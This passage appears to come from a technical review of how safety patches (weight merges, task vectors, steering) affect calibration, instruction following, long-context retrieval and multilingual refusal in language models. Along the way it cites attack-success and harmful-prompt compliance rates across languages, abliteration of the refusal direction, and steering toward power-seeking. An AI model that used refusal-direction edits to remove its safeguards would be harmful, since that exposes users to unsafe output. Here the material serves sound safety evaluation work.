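Moving the weights one tenth of the way back towards the base model lowered the safety score by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. For Gemma, this removed about two thirds of the safety gain from instruction tuning and restored about a fifth of the lost calibration.

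Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Qwen's scores don't quite support this, because all nine of its merges scored between 1.0 and 2.5 points below the base, though these differences are small and could be noise. For an organisation that would deploy the merge in place of the instruct model, the relevant comparison is with the instruct model, which scored 82.8, rather than with the base.

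Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, varied by no more than about four points across all Qwen versions and three across all Gemma versions. Hu and colleagues did not measure attack success, so it is unknown how much refusal the merges lost.

### Strengths above 1

Hu and colleagues also measured calibration in their extrapolated versions of Gemma-3-12B, taking the strength of this weight edit up to 2.

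| λ | BBH accuracy | BBH ECE | GPQA accuracy | GPQA ECE | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruct) | 63.3% | 0.325 | 33.6% | 0.597 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1 | 62.8% | 0.339 | 32.6% | 0.622 | 38.4% | 0.548 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.2 | 61.7% | 0.354 | 32.3% | 0.635 | 36.7% | 0.565 | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| 1.4 | 59.0% | 0.386 | 30.3% | 0.661 | 32.5% | 0.591 | 64.5% | 42.2% |
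| 1.6 | 53.7% | 0.433 | 29.2% | 0.674 | 26.0% | 0.624 | 50.5% | 21.4% |
| 1.8 | 43.6% | 0.529 | 27.9% | 0.678 | 17.8% | 0.670 | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| 2.0 | 31.7% | 0.612 | 24.7% | 0.669 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 10.3% | 0.6% |

Accuracy fell on every test, and calibration error (ECE) generally rose. The paper calls the decline monotonic, which is slightly too strong, because ECE fell at two of the steps on GPQA and one on MMLU-Pro. At λ = 1.1 the model lost only 1.7 points on IFEval and less than one point on MATH, but by λ = 1.4 it had lost almost a quarter of its MATH score. Testing only at λ = 1.1 could therefore make a little extra strength look harmless.

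Scaling the patch beyond full strength (λ = 1) increased calibration error mostly by lowering accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the sum of accuracy and ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, was about 93% at λ = 1 and 79% at λ = 2, so average confidence probably fell. Accuracy fell faster, leaving the model barely better than guessing among ten options but still close to 80% confident. Between the base and instruct models, confidence rose sharply while accuracy stayed roughly level. An ECE score alone can't distinguish a loss of accuracy from a rise in confidence.

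### What this implies for safety patches

The vector in these experiments contains all the changes developers made after pretraining, including the chat format, instruction following, much of the mathematical skill, preferences for certain styles of answer, and refusals. The results show that weight arithmetic can change calibration a great deal and that extrapolation is dangerous, but they don't show how a vector containing only safety changes would affect calibration.

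The evidence on calibration matters most for MergeAlign, because it uses an instruct model's entire task vector at full strength. Adding such a vector to a base model raised calibration error in all eight models that Hu and colleagues tested. The merge that gave the medical model its near-perfect safety score could therefore also have made it overconfident in its medical answers. However, the specialist model might already have been overconfident from its own training, and nobody has published calibration measurements for this merge.

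It is hard to predict whether narrower patches would improve calibration, harm it or leave it unchanged. RESTA's vector should exclude most of instruction tuning's effect on confidence, because both of the models it compares have been instruction-tuned. A rank-one edit that makes a model more likely to refuse might also make it less likely to give a definite answer.

No published study appears to compare calibration error before and after applying a safety vector, a safety merge or safety steering, and recent broad evaluations omit it. Han and Takahashi tested their rank-one patch on 15 benchmarks, none of which measures confidence. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, most of them run-time steering, on eleven measures of side effects, which include truthfulness, social bias and refusal but not calibration.

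*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) has the closest result for a weight edit. Deleting the refusal direction, which is the opposite of a safety patch, slightly lowered the confidence that a Gemma model stated and raised the confidence that a Qwen model stated. For merging, *EpiCaR* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) for interpolations between base models and versions fine-tuned for reasoning rather than safety. The merges helped larger models more, and calibration results for Llama-3.2-1B were mixed.

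Run-time steering can certainly change confidence when an engineer aims for that:

- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers built a vector from cases of high and low confidence in Gemma 3 27B. Steering with it moved the share of questions that the model declined to answer from 66.5% at one extreme to 7.0% at the other.
- *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) describes steering against an overconfidence direction. This lowered ECE in all six combinations of model and dataset, usually most at a moderate strength, after which the benefit levelled off or shrank.
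- *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports gains in both accuracy and calibration on three models from steering towards correct answers.

A single direction can therefore change a model's confidence, and a safety vector that overlaps with such a direction could change it by accident. How much the two overlap is an open question. The abstention result is one reason to measure the overlap, since declining to answer a hard question and refusing a harmful one can produce similar text.

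### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard repair for an overconfident model. A model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each option and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 spreads the probabilities out. The engineer chooses the T that gives the correct answers in a labelled sample the highest probability overall. If the top option in a four-option question has a logit of 3.30 and the others have 0, the top option gets a probability of 90% at T = 1 and 40% at T = 4.75. If all 100 answers in the earlier example had these logits, raising T to 4.75 would reduce ECE from 0.50 to zero, but the same 60 answers would still be wrong.

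Dividing all the logits by the temperature T doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays the same. In most models, an engineer can also store T in the weights by dividing the final output matrix and any bias by T. This edit would have a known effect on confidence, but it would also make sampled text more random.

A single temperature can work well across tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a value of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback on several separate tests. The paper warns that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found less reliable results on four newer models. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions after fitting T either to questions of the same kind or to Alpaca, a general set of questions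 and answers:

| Model | No scaling | Fitted to similar questions | Fitted to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The repair worked on all four models when the temperature was fitted on matching data, but fitting it on Alpaca made two of them worse than no repair. This was a hard test because Alpaca differs from the multiple-choice questions in both format and subject. Jin and colleagues were also promoting a training method as the alternative. Still, an engineer who patches a model should refit the temperature afterwards on questions like those the model will face. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, address uneven overconfidence by predicting a separate temperature for each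 token, which requires training an extra component.

Raising the temperature also does little to change how certain a model sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that even at the maximum temperature, models still preferred expressing certainty to expressing doubt. The confidence a model states in words can differ in either direction from the confidence in its token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, asking for a stated confidence and then applying temperature scaling often cut ECE by more than half. A patch could worsen the calibration of one kind of confidence but not the other, so measuring token probabilities doesn't show whether users will read too much certainty into the answers.

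Adjusting the temperature also cannot restore an ability that a patch has destroyed. At λ = 1.8, a suitable temperature could probably remove most of Gemma's calibration error of 0.670 on MMLU-Pro, but the model would still get 82% of the questions wrong.

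## Instruction following and long-context retrieval

Steering can make a model overlook a number stated in its prompt. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power-seeking and gave it a GSM8K problem about tipping one fifth on a $15 pizza delivery. The steered model said it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza "is not provided". Without steering, the model gave the right answer, $18.

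On 100 GSM8K problems, this steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. In 11 answers the model wrongly claimed that information was missing, which accounts for at most half of the lost accuracy. These errors are still relevant to instruction following and long-context retrieval, because obeying a word limit or finding one fact in a long report also requires the model to pick a few words out of its prompt.

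### How attention selects tokens

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies every token's activation by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, and the key describes what a token has to offer. The head scores token j from position i by comparing the two:

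s_ij = ⟨q_i, k_j⟩ / √d′

Here ⟨q, k⟩ is the inner product and d′ is the number of entries in a query. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities. Its output is the average of the values, using those weights.

A few tokens usually get most of an attention head's attention. Luo and colleagues found that in prompts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of it. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail tokens.

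Query steering adds the same vector, λr, to every query. The score of token j then changes by λ⟨r, k_j⟩/√d′. If every token's score changed by the same amount, the weights would stay as they were, so only the change in one token's score relative to another's matters:

change in (s_ij − s_ij′) = (λ/√d′) ⟨r, k_j − k_j′⟩

Take a head with d′ = 4 and a query of (2, 0, 0, 0). Suppose the prompt has two tokens, a price with the key (3, 0, 0, 0) and a filler word with the key (1, 2, 0, 0). Their scores are 3 and 1, so the price gets 88% of the attention. Let r = (0, 1, 0, 0). At λ = 1, the filler's score rises to 2 and the price's share falls to 73%. At λ = 3, the filler's score is 4 and the price's share is 27%.

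Luo and colleagues call this effect attention rerouting. They applied the power-seeking vector to ordinary prompts at λ = 4 and compared each head's attention with and without steering at each step of generating an answer. In 31% of these comparisons, the focus tokens together lost at least ten percentage points of attention.

### Instruction following under steering

IFBench, like IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, but it is newer and harder. It has 300 prompts and 58 kinds of constraint, chosen to differ from those developers commonly train on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores about 78% on IFEval but only 26.2% on IFBench.

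Luo and colleagues compared their method, SKOP, with seven other steering methods and with LoRA fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour. They aimed to increase truthfulness and three traits: power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. The trait column below averages a judge's scores from 1 to 4, and the TruthfulQA column combines truthfulness with informativeness. Higher scores in both mean stronger steering. The last four columns measure side effects.

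| Method | Where it acts | Traits | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | Query and key weights | 2.29 | 55.4 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |
| CAA | Residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| ITI | Outputs of attention heads | 2.44 | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
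| DISCO-Q | Queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Comm Steer | Input to attention | 2.72 | 81.6 | 6.0 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 10.2 |
| Angular Steer | Input to attention, by rotation | 2.12 | 56.9 | 19.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Conditional activation steering | Residual stream, for some inputs | 2.08 | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| SADI | Outputs of attention heads, scaled to the input | 2.43 | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
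| SKOP | Queries | 2.60 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

IFBench scores fell to between 6.0% and 19.5% under the seven other steering methods, but only to 25.0% under SKOP. SKOP had almost the same effect on the traits and on truthfulness as DISCO-Q, which is plain query steering. SKOP still lowered the GSM8K score by 8.6 points, though Luo and colleagues used only 100 GSM8K problems.

The steering strengths that Luo and colleagues chose make the other methods look worse than they would in careful use. They set each λ for the greatest steering effect and measured side effects at that setting. Two of the methods scored no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, where questions typically have four options, and nobody would knowingly deploy a model that impaired. An engineer who limited the loss of ability, as Raj did, would have chosen smaller values and seen less damage. The comparison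 between DISCO-Q and SKOP is more informative because their steering effects are so similar.

On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the IFBench score fell from 19.8% to 18.0% under SKOP and to between 5.2% and 18.1% under the other methods. Angular Steer did as well as SKOP on this test but changed the traits much less.

### How the projection works

SKOP stands for Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections. It removes the part of r that does most to shift attention between focus tokens and tail tokens. To find that part, Luo and colleagues run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts. For each head, they pair focus tokens a with tail tokens b and compute

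Σ = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

The average squared change in the gap between a focus score and a tail score due to steering is then (λ²/d′) rᵀΣr, which has the same form as COAST's formula for collateral damage.

A few directions account for most of Σ. Luo and colleagues take enough of them to cover 90% of its total, put them into the columns of a matrix U, and replace r with

r̃ = r − UUᵀr

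In the two-token example, the key difference is (2, −2, 0, 0). Removing that direction turns r from (0, 1, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which raises both scores equally, so the price now keeps 88% of the attention at any strength. Luo and colleagues make this correction only in the 20% of heads where r would change the gap most, and keep the original vector in the rest.

A query affects the model only through attention, so a stricter rule that prevented every change in attention weights would also stop a query shift from having any effect. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version of this rule on truthfulness. Removing the directions responsible for just 20% of the variation among keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

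Luo and colleagues suspect that SKOP still steers mainly by redistributing attention among the focus tokens. This is possible only because the correction is incomplete. If r̃ changed the scores of all focus and tail tokens by the same amount, no attention would move. The uncorrected heads also contribute. At λ = 4, steering them alone raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.1 to 58.2, two thirds of the rise under SKOP as a whole.

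The projection changes the direction of the vectors as well as shortening them. As a control, Luo and colleagues kept the original directions in the high-risk heads but shortened the vectors to the length they would have after projection. The TruthfulQA score was nearly the same (64.5, against 64.1 for SKOP), but the average of HellaSwag and GSM8K was only 36.4%, against 62.6% for SKOP. This supports the view that a better direction can reduce damage without reducing the intended effect.

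The result doesn't depend on GSM8K being both one of the tests and the source of a quarter of the 4,000 prompts. When Luo and colleagues used only general instructions to find the directions, the average over the four ability tests was 52.4%, compared with 55.5% for the mixed prompts and 26.6% for plain query steering.

### Retrieval from longer prompts

Long-context tests measure whether a model can use information from anywhere in a prompt of thousands of tokens. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the examiner hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it at the end. *RULER* (2024) extends this to 13 artificial tasks, which include following a chain of references, counting words and answering questions. Luo and colleagues used RULER's simplest kind of task, which has a single needle.

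Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was steered with a vector meant to make it put its whole response in quotation marks. The vector was the difference between the model's average activations with and without that instruction. The table gives the share of needles the model found and, in brackets, the share of its responses that were in quotation marks.

| Prompt length (tokens) | No steering | DISCO-Q | Comm Steer | SKOP |
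|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% (88.5%) | 98.3% (89.6%) | 99.8% (84.6%) |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% (82.3%) | 91.2% (83.2%) | 99.5% (82.1%) |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 89.1% (65.5%) | 79.9% (74.9%) | 95.0% (79.8%) |
| 8,000 | 98.3% | 81.7% (53.8%) | 68.2% (73.1%) | 92.1% (76.5%) |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 72.6% (36.4%) | 55.7% (65.8%) | 88.2% (71.6%) |

No method lost as much as two points at 1,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens DISCO-Q lost 25 points, Comm Steer lost 42, and SKOP lost almost 10. A retrieval test with short prompts would have shown almost none of this loss.

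The formula for attention weights may explain why length matters so much. Suppose an attention head gives the needle a score 12 higher than that of every filler token. The needle then gets 99% of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens and 91% among 16,000. If steering narrows the gap to 8, the needle gets 75% in the short prompt but only 16% in the long one. Real models have many heads and process much more varied text, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

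The experiment covers one model and a formatting habit, so it doesn't show how much retrieval ability a model would lose from a safety vector. It may also understate the losses on harder tasks. The original *RULER* study tested 17 models, and almost all of them got worse on its other tasks as prompts grew longer, despite perfect scores on the ordinary needle test. The needle test also barely distinguished the merged models in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025), which combined Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version built for million-token prompts. Most of the merged models found nearly every needle.

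### When a query shift is a weight edit

An engineer can store query steering in the weights as a new bias if it applies the same vector at every token, including those in the prompt. SKOP's corrected vectors are also fixed, so an engineer could store them the same way. Comm Steer adds its vector to z, the input to attention. This changes the query, key and value by constant amounts, so an engineer can store it as three biases. Both methods that lost so many needles therefore have an equivalent weight edit.

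Llama models rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. A shift added before this rotation is equivalent to a bias, but a shift added afterwards is not, because the matching bias would have to differ at every position.

For other patches the evidence is weaker. A safety vector usually changes the query and key matrices themselves, by ΔW_q and ΔW_k. The score then changes by

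(⟨ΔW_q z_i, k_j⟩ + ⟨q_i, ΔW_k z_j⟩ + ⟨ΔW_q z_i, ΔW_k z_j⟩) / √d′

which depends on both tokens. Attention can shift here as well, but no single vector r describes the change, and SKOP can't correct it. Rank-one edits like Han and Takahashi's strengthen a direction in the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries, keys and values from that stream. Luo and colleagues left this case for future work because all of these change together.

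The LoRA row in the first table gives direct evidence about changing query and key weights, with IFBench falling by 9.4 points and GSM8K by 46. LoRA also lowered scores on the ability tests more as the number of training examples grew. The training run was small and targeted behaviours other than refusal, so the result is more a warning about changing these weights than a measurement of what safety patches do.

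### Instruction following after safety patches

Direct measurements on safety patches show much smaller losses. Djuhera and colleagues compared four kinds of patch and found that RESTA lowered IFEval scores most, by 0.75 points on average. Merging with the original instruct model lowered them by 0.3 points on average. SafeLoRA, which projects a fine-tuned model's LoRA corrections onto the directions in which alignment training changed the weights, lowered them by less than 0.1 points. SafeMERGE raised the score in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 0.4 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so many of these changes amount to one or two prompts.

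These steady scores are good evidence that the patched models can still follow simple, checkable instructions, since IFEval scores did fall when Hu and colleagues merged Llama's instruct model back towards its base model.

A model can score well on IFEval even if the content of its answers is wrong. For example, a response with exactly three bullet points can pass even if all three are false. When RESTA harmed mathematical performance most, the IFEval score fell by only 0.8 points.

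These losses are small and those under steering are large, probably owing more to the strength of the change than to where it is stored. Luo and colleagues pushed each method to its greatest effect, while Djuhera and colleagues compared patches meant to keep the model useful. The tests also differ in difficulty. IFBench scores after a safety vector or safety merge seem to be unavailable, so a patch might weaken a model's ability to follow less familiar instructions even if it still follows the familiar ones in IFEval.

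Adding several task vectors together can also make the merged model's output worse. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) explains that fine-tuning for a task usually strengthens instruction following too, so each vector contains some of both, and adding the vectors counts the shared part more than once. To reduce this, the paper gives less weight to layers where a vector mostly carries instruction following. The risk should be smaller for RESTA's vector, which leaves out most of what instruction tuning adds.

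### Long context after merging

No published study appears to report RULER or long-document scores from before and after a safety patch. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts in their evaluation, but they measured general ability with 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from BIG-bench Hard (BBH).

Computing time is one likely reason for the gap. *Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a full RULER run at 32,000 tokens takes about nine hours on one GPU. That is practical for one patched model, but comparing six patches on eight models would take more than 400 hours.

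*Command A* (2025) describes the closest case to a safety merge. Cohere trained separate experts in areas such as code, mathematics and safety, then averaged their weights into a commercial model with 111 billion parameters. The merged model scored only 1.8% lower on average than the experts. Cohere also found that training after pretraining generally damaged long-context performance and that the loss was hard to recover, but merging an expert back with the original base model restored much of it. The finished model scored 96.7% on RULER at 16,000 tokens and 90.0% at 128,000, but Cohere had trained it further after merging, so those scores don't isolate the effect of the merge or of the safety expert.

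*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a merge of three models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one specialized in code, one in tool use and one in long documents. The merge involved no further training. The table shows average scores on RULER's question-answering tasks at lengths from 7,000 to 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Average RULER score |
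|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.6% |
| Long-document specialist | 78.9% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.1% |
| TIES | 76.2% |
| Fisher merging | 57.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 79.7% |

Task arithmetic lost more than a third of what the specialist had gained over the original model. Fisher merging, which weights each parameter by an estimate of its importance, lost all of it. Yuan and colleagues explain that each specialist had changed many weights that the others left alone, so averaging shrank those changes to a third of their size. Their method keeps these changes at full size or enlarges them slightly. Most individual scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests about 128 questions per test, so gaps of two or three points mean little. None of the three specialists was a safety model.

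Two studies of ordinary training show that weight edits can also repair long-context ability. In *PRISM* (2026), an extra stage of training on texts of up to 8,000 tokens severely damaged an 8-billion-parameter Granite model's performance on longer ones. The best repair merged 15% of the base model with 85% of the newly trained one, then trained the result briefly on long texts. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes a repair that needed no extra training. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning had weakened long-range retrieval in models that combine attention with other kinds of layer. Restoring the earlier "routing" weights, which help determine which parts of the text the model attends to, recovered much of that ability. In a 5-billion-parameter model, this lowered scores by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on a harder mathematics test. Retrieval can thus depend on weights that have little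 effect on mathematics scores, so a safety patch that disturbed those weights could damage retrieval while leaving a GSM8K score almost unchanged.

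## Languages other than English

A safety patch made from English prompts might make a model safer in Swahili, less capable in it, or both. Papers often conflate these effects by reporting one multilingual safety score beside one multilingual ability score, each averaged over several languages. A patch can improve safety without preserving ability, or the reverse, so each effect needs separate evidence.

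Models are often less safe in other languages to begin with. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 1.9% of them in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. A gap remains in newer models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, found that attacks on Qwen3-8B using MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, succeeded 9% of the time in Chinese and 28% in Nepali.

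### Refusal directions across languages

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each language as the usual difference between average activations. The directions were roughly parallel across languages in which the model already refuses reliably ("safety-aligned" languages), so a direction computed from English should also work in German or Korean. When they added the English direction to the activations of Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful prompts fell to zero in most of the 14 languages tested. Directions from German and Thai did about as well.

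Yoruba was the exception and the only language in the set with very few digital resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows compliance with harmful prompts before and after adding the English direction.

| Language | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
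| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% |
| Yoruba | Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% |

The English direction roughly halved compliance with harmful requests in the three languages where compliance was high, but the model still answers about 40% of such requests in Bashkir or Tajik.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik prompts worked much less well, even in their own languages, probably because the model treats harmful and harmless requests in these languages almost alike. The difference between the averages therefore contains little about refusal. Ivanova concludes that such directions don't reliably change refusal in any language, which is slightly too strong, since the Tajik direction had a clear effect in Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer used for the experiment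 but closer to it several layers later, so a different layer might have given a better result.

Wang and colleagues attribute weak refusal outside English to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the model's activations, but their measurements only partly support this. In Llama, the two groups of prompts were better separated in Yoruba than in German, although the model was far safer in German.

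Both studies steered at run time, but their vectors were constant, so an engineer could store them as biases. Both also relied on machine translation, and Ivanova's checkers knew languages related to Bashkir, Tajik and Belarusian, but not those languages. The experiments measured refusal and do not show whether steering affected the model's ability in these languages.

### Weight edits made from English data

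Rank-One Safety Injection gives more direct evidence about weight edits. Abu Shairah and colleagues computed one safety direction from English prompts and another from Arabic translations of them. With the English direction, Yi-6B-Chat's refusal rate for harmful Arabic prompts rose from 34.6% to 77.8%. With the Arabic direction, it reached only 50.9%. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.2-1B, which refused 86.7% with the English direction and 84.7% with the Arabic one. As with Bashkir, the language that most needs protection may be a poor source for the patch. In Arabic, Abu Shairah and colleagues measured only refusals of harmful prompts, so their results don't show whether the edited models became worse at the language or started refusing harmless requests in it.

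Bhardwaj and colleagues got a similar result earlier with RESTA. They made their safety vector from English questions and answers, then asked patched models harmful questions in three languages. The table shows average results for two LoRA models, one tuned on Chinese instructions and one on English.

| Language of the questions | Original Llama-2 | After fine-tuning | After RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|
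| English | 2.2% unsafe | 34.6% | 14.3% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% |

The vector removed 59% of the unsafe answers in English, 49% in Vietnamese and 31% in Chinese. The paper also gives results for fully tuned models, but the patched scores for Chinese questions exactly match the Vietnamese LoRA scores, so one set is probably a copying error. A LoRA model tuned on Hindi improved from 21.2% to 6.2%, but it was tested on English questions.

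RESTA lowered the LoRA models' scores from 65.0% to 64.2% on a Chinese commonsense test, from 41.5% to 40.6% on a Hindi inference test, and from 90% to 89% on an English commonsense test. The fully tuned models lost 0.2 points in Hindi and nothing in the other two languages. The Hindi test could not have revealed much damage, because guessing among its three options earns 33%. Each model was evaluated on only one test, so any loss of Hindi ability in a Chinese model would also have gone unnoticed.

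Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, designed an edit for languages that the English safety mechanism doesn't fit. They looked for "safety neurons", units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The sets found for high-resource languages such as English overlapped considerably, while those for languages with little digital text overlapped less, both with English and with one another. Their edit, ΔW, changes only weights that feed these neurons, and minimises

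‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖²

X_harm contains activations from harmful prompts in the weaker language, X_safe contains activations from harmless prompts, and D is the gap between the neurons' current responses and those that English prompts produce. The first term closes the gap, and the second, weighted by γ, discourages changes on harmless prompts. If harmful prompts gave the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (1, 0), an edit that depended only on the second number could satisfy both terms. The method also penalizes large edits and limits their rank to keep them simple.

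Liang and colleagues report much lower attack success across eight languages with negligible loss of general reasoning. But their method protects performance only on inputs that resemble its sample of harmless inputs, so performance could still drop in a language or task missing from that sample. *Soteria* (2025) reports fewer harmful outputs in languages at every resource level after editing attention heads chosen for their importance to each language.

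### Combining a safety model with a language model

Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, built a model from parts of two others, both fine-tuned from the same instruct model. They fine-tuned one copy, the language expert, on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in a single language, and the other, the safety expert, on 2,000 English safety examples.

Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP, which processes each token separately. For every module m, Shin and Hwang measured how far each expert had moved from the original weights, relative to their size, and expressed this as a share of the expert's total:

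r_m = ‖ΔW_m‖ / ‖W_m‖

p_m = r_m / Σₖ rₖ

If the safety expert's share is larger by more than 0.001, the merged model takes the safety expert's module. If the language expert's share is larger by more than 0.001, it takes the language expert's module. Otherwise it takes the average of the two. Llama-3.1-8B has 64 such modules, so a typical share is about 0.016. A module with shares of 0.018 for safety and 0.015 for language would come from the safety expert, while one with shares of 0.0160 and 0.0155 would be averaged. The layer-wise version makes the same comparison for whole layers. Both versions depend on how much the weights changed, which is only a rough guide to what the change does.

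The next table gives the share of MultiJail answers that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe for the layer-wise version. "Expert" means the language expert.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Expert | Merged | Qwen 3 8B: original | Expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 36.1% | 54.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 40.1% | 6.8% |
| Bengali | 36.6% | 36.9% | 24.8% | 17.0% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
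| Swahili | 14.7% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 27.2% | 27.9% | 29.9% |
| Telugu | 42.8% | 41.8% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 41.2% | 33.7% |

For Llama, merging made every language expert safer, and in three languages the merged model was also much safer than the original. For Qwen, merging mostly undid the harm from language training, but Swahili didn't improve at all. The merge had little safety to transfer there because Qwen's safety expert was no safer than the original model in Swahili or Telugu.

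The Swahili figures are too unreliable to support firm conclusions. Qwen3Guard rated 14.7% of the original Llama's Swahili answers unsafe, while a second judge, Gemma-3-27B, rated 55.9% unsafe. When Shin and Hwang compared both judges with human labels on 50 prompts per language, Qwen3Guard matched the human labels on all the Korean answers but only 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma matched them on 88% of the Korean answers and 64% of the Swahili ones.

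They measured ability with three tests. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, Belebele tests reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. Shin and Hwang supplied their own Korean translation where needed. The MGSM results for the layer-wise version show why the choice of baseline matters:

| Language | Llama: original | Expert | Merged | Qwen: original | Expert | Merged |
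|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 62.4% | 53.2% | 57.6% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 85.6% |
| Bengali | 49.6% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 57.2% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Swahili | 57.6% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% | 39.6% |
| Telugu | 36.4% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Average | 51.5% | 48.8% | 50.2% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Training the Korean expert lowered the original Llama instruct model's score by 9.2 points. Merging recovered 4.4 of those points, leaving the merged model 4.8 points below the original. The knowledge and reading scores changed less in most cases. On Belebele, merging lowered the Korean Llama expert's score from 69.3% to 66.1% and raised the Swahili expert's from 48.0% to 50.6%.

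### How an average hides a loss

If a patch lowers accuracy by L points in one of n languages, the average falls by only L/n. Suppose a patch raises accuracy by 1 point in nine languages and lowers it by 15 in a tenth. The change in the average is

(9 × 1 − 15) / 10 = −0.6

A reader who saw only the average would think the patch had done almost no harm, even though the model would be much worse for speakers of the tenth language.

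English safety training raised Qwen's average MGSM score from 52.8% to 54.2%, but its Swahili score fell from 42.8% to 34.4%, or 21 fewer problems out of 250. The resulting model, called the safety expert, was fine-tuned rather than patched, but the merged models contain parts of it. Merging it with the Swahili expert by task arithmetic gave a Swahili score of 38.4%, although the average over the four languages was slightly above the original. The layer-wise merge solved eight fewer Swahili problems than the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

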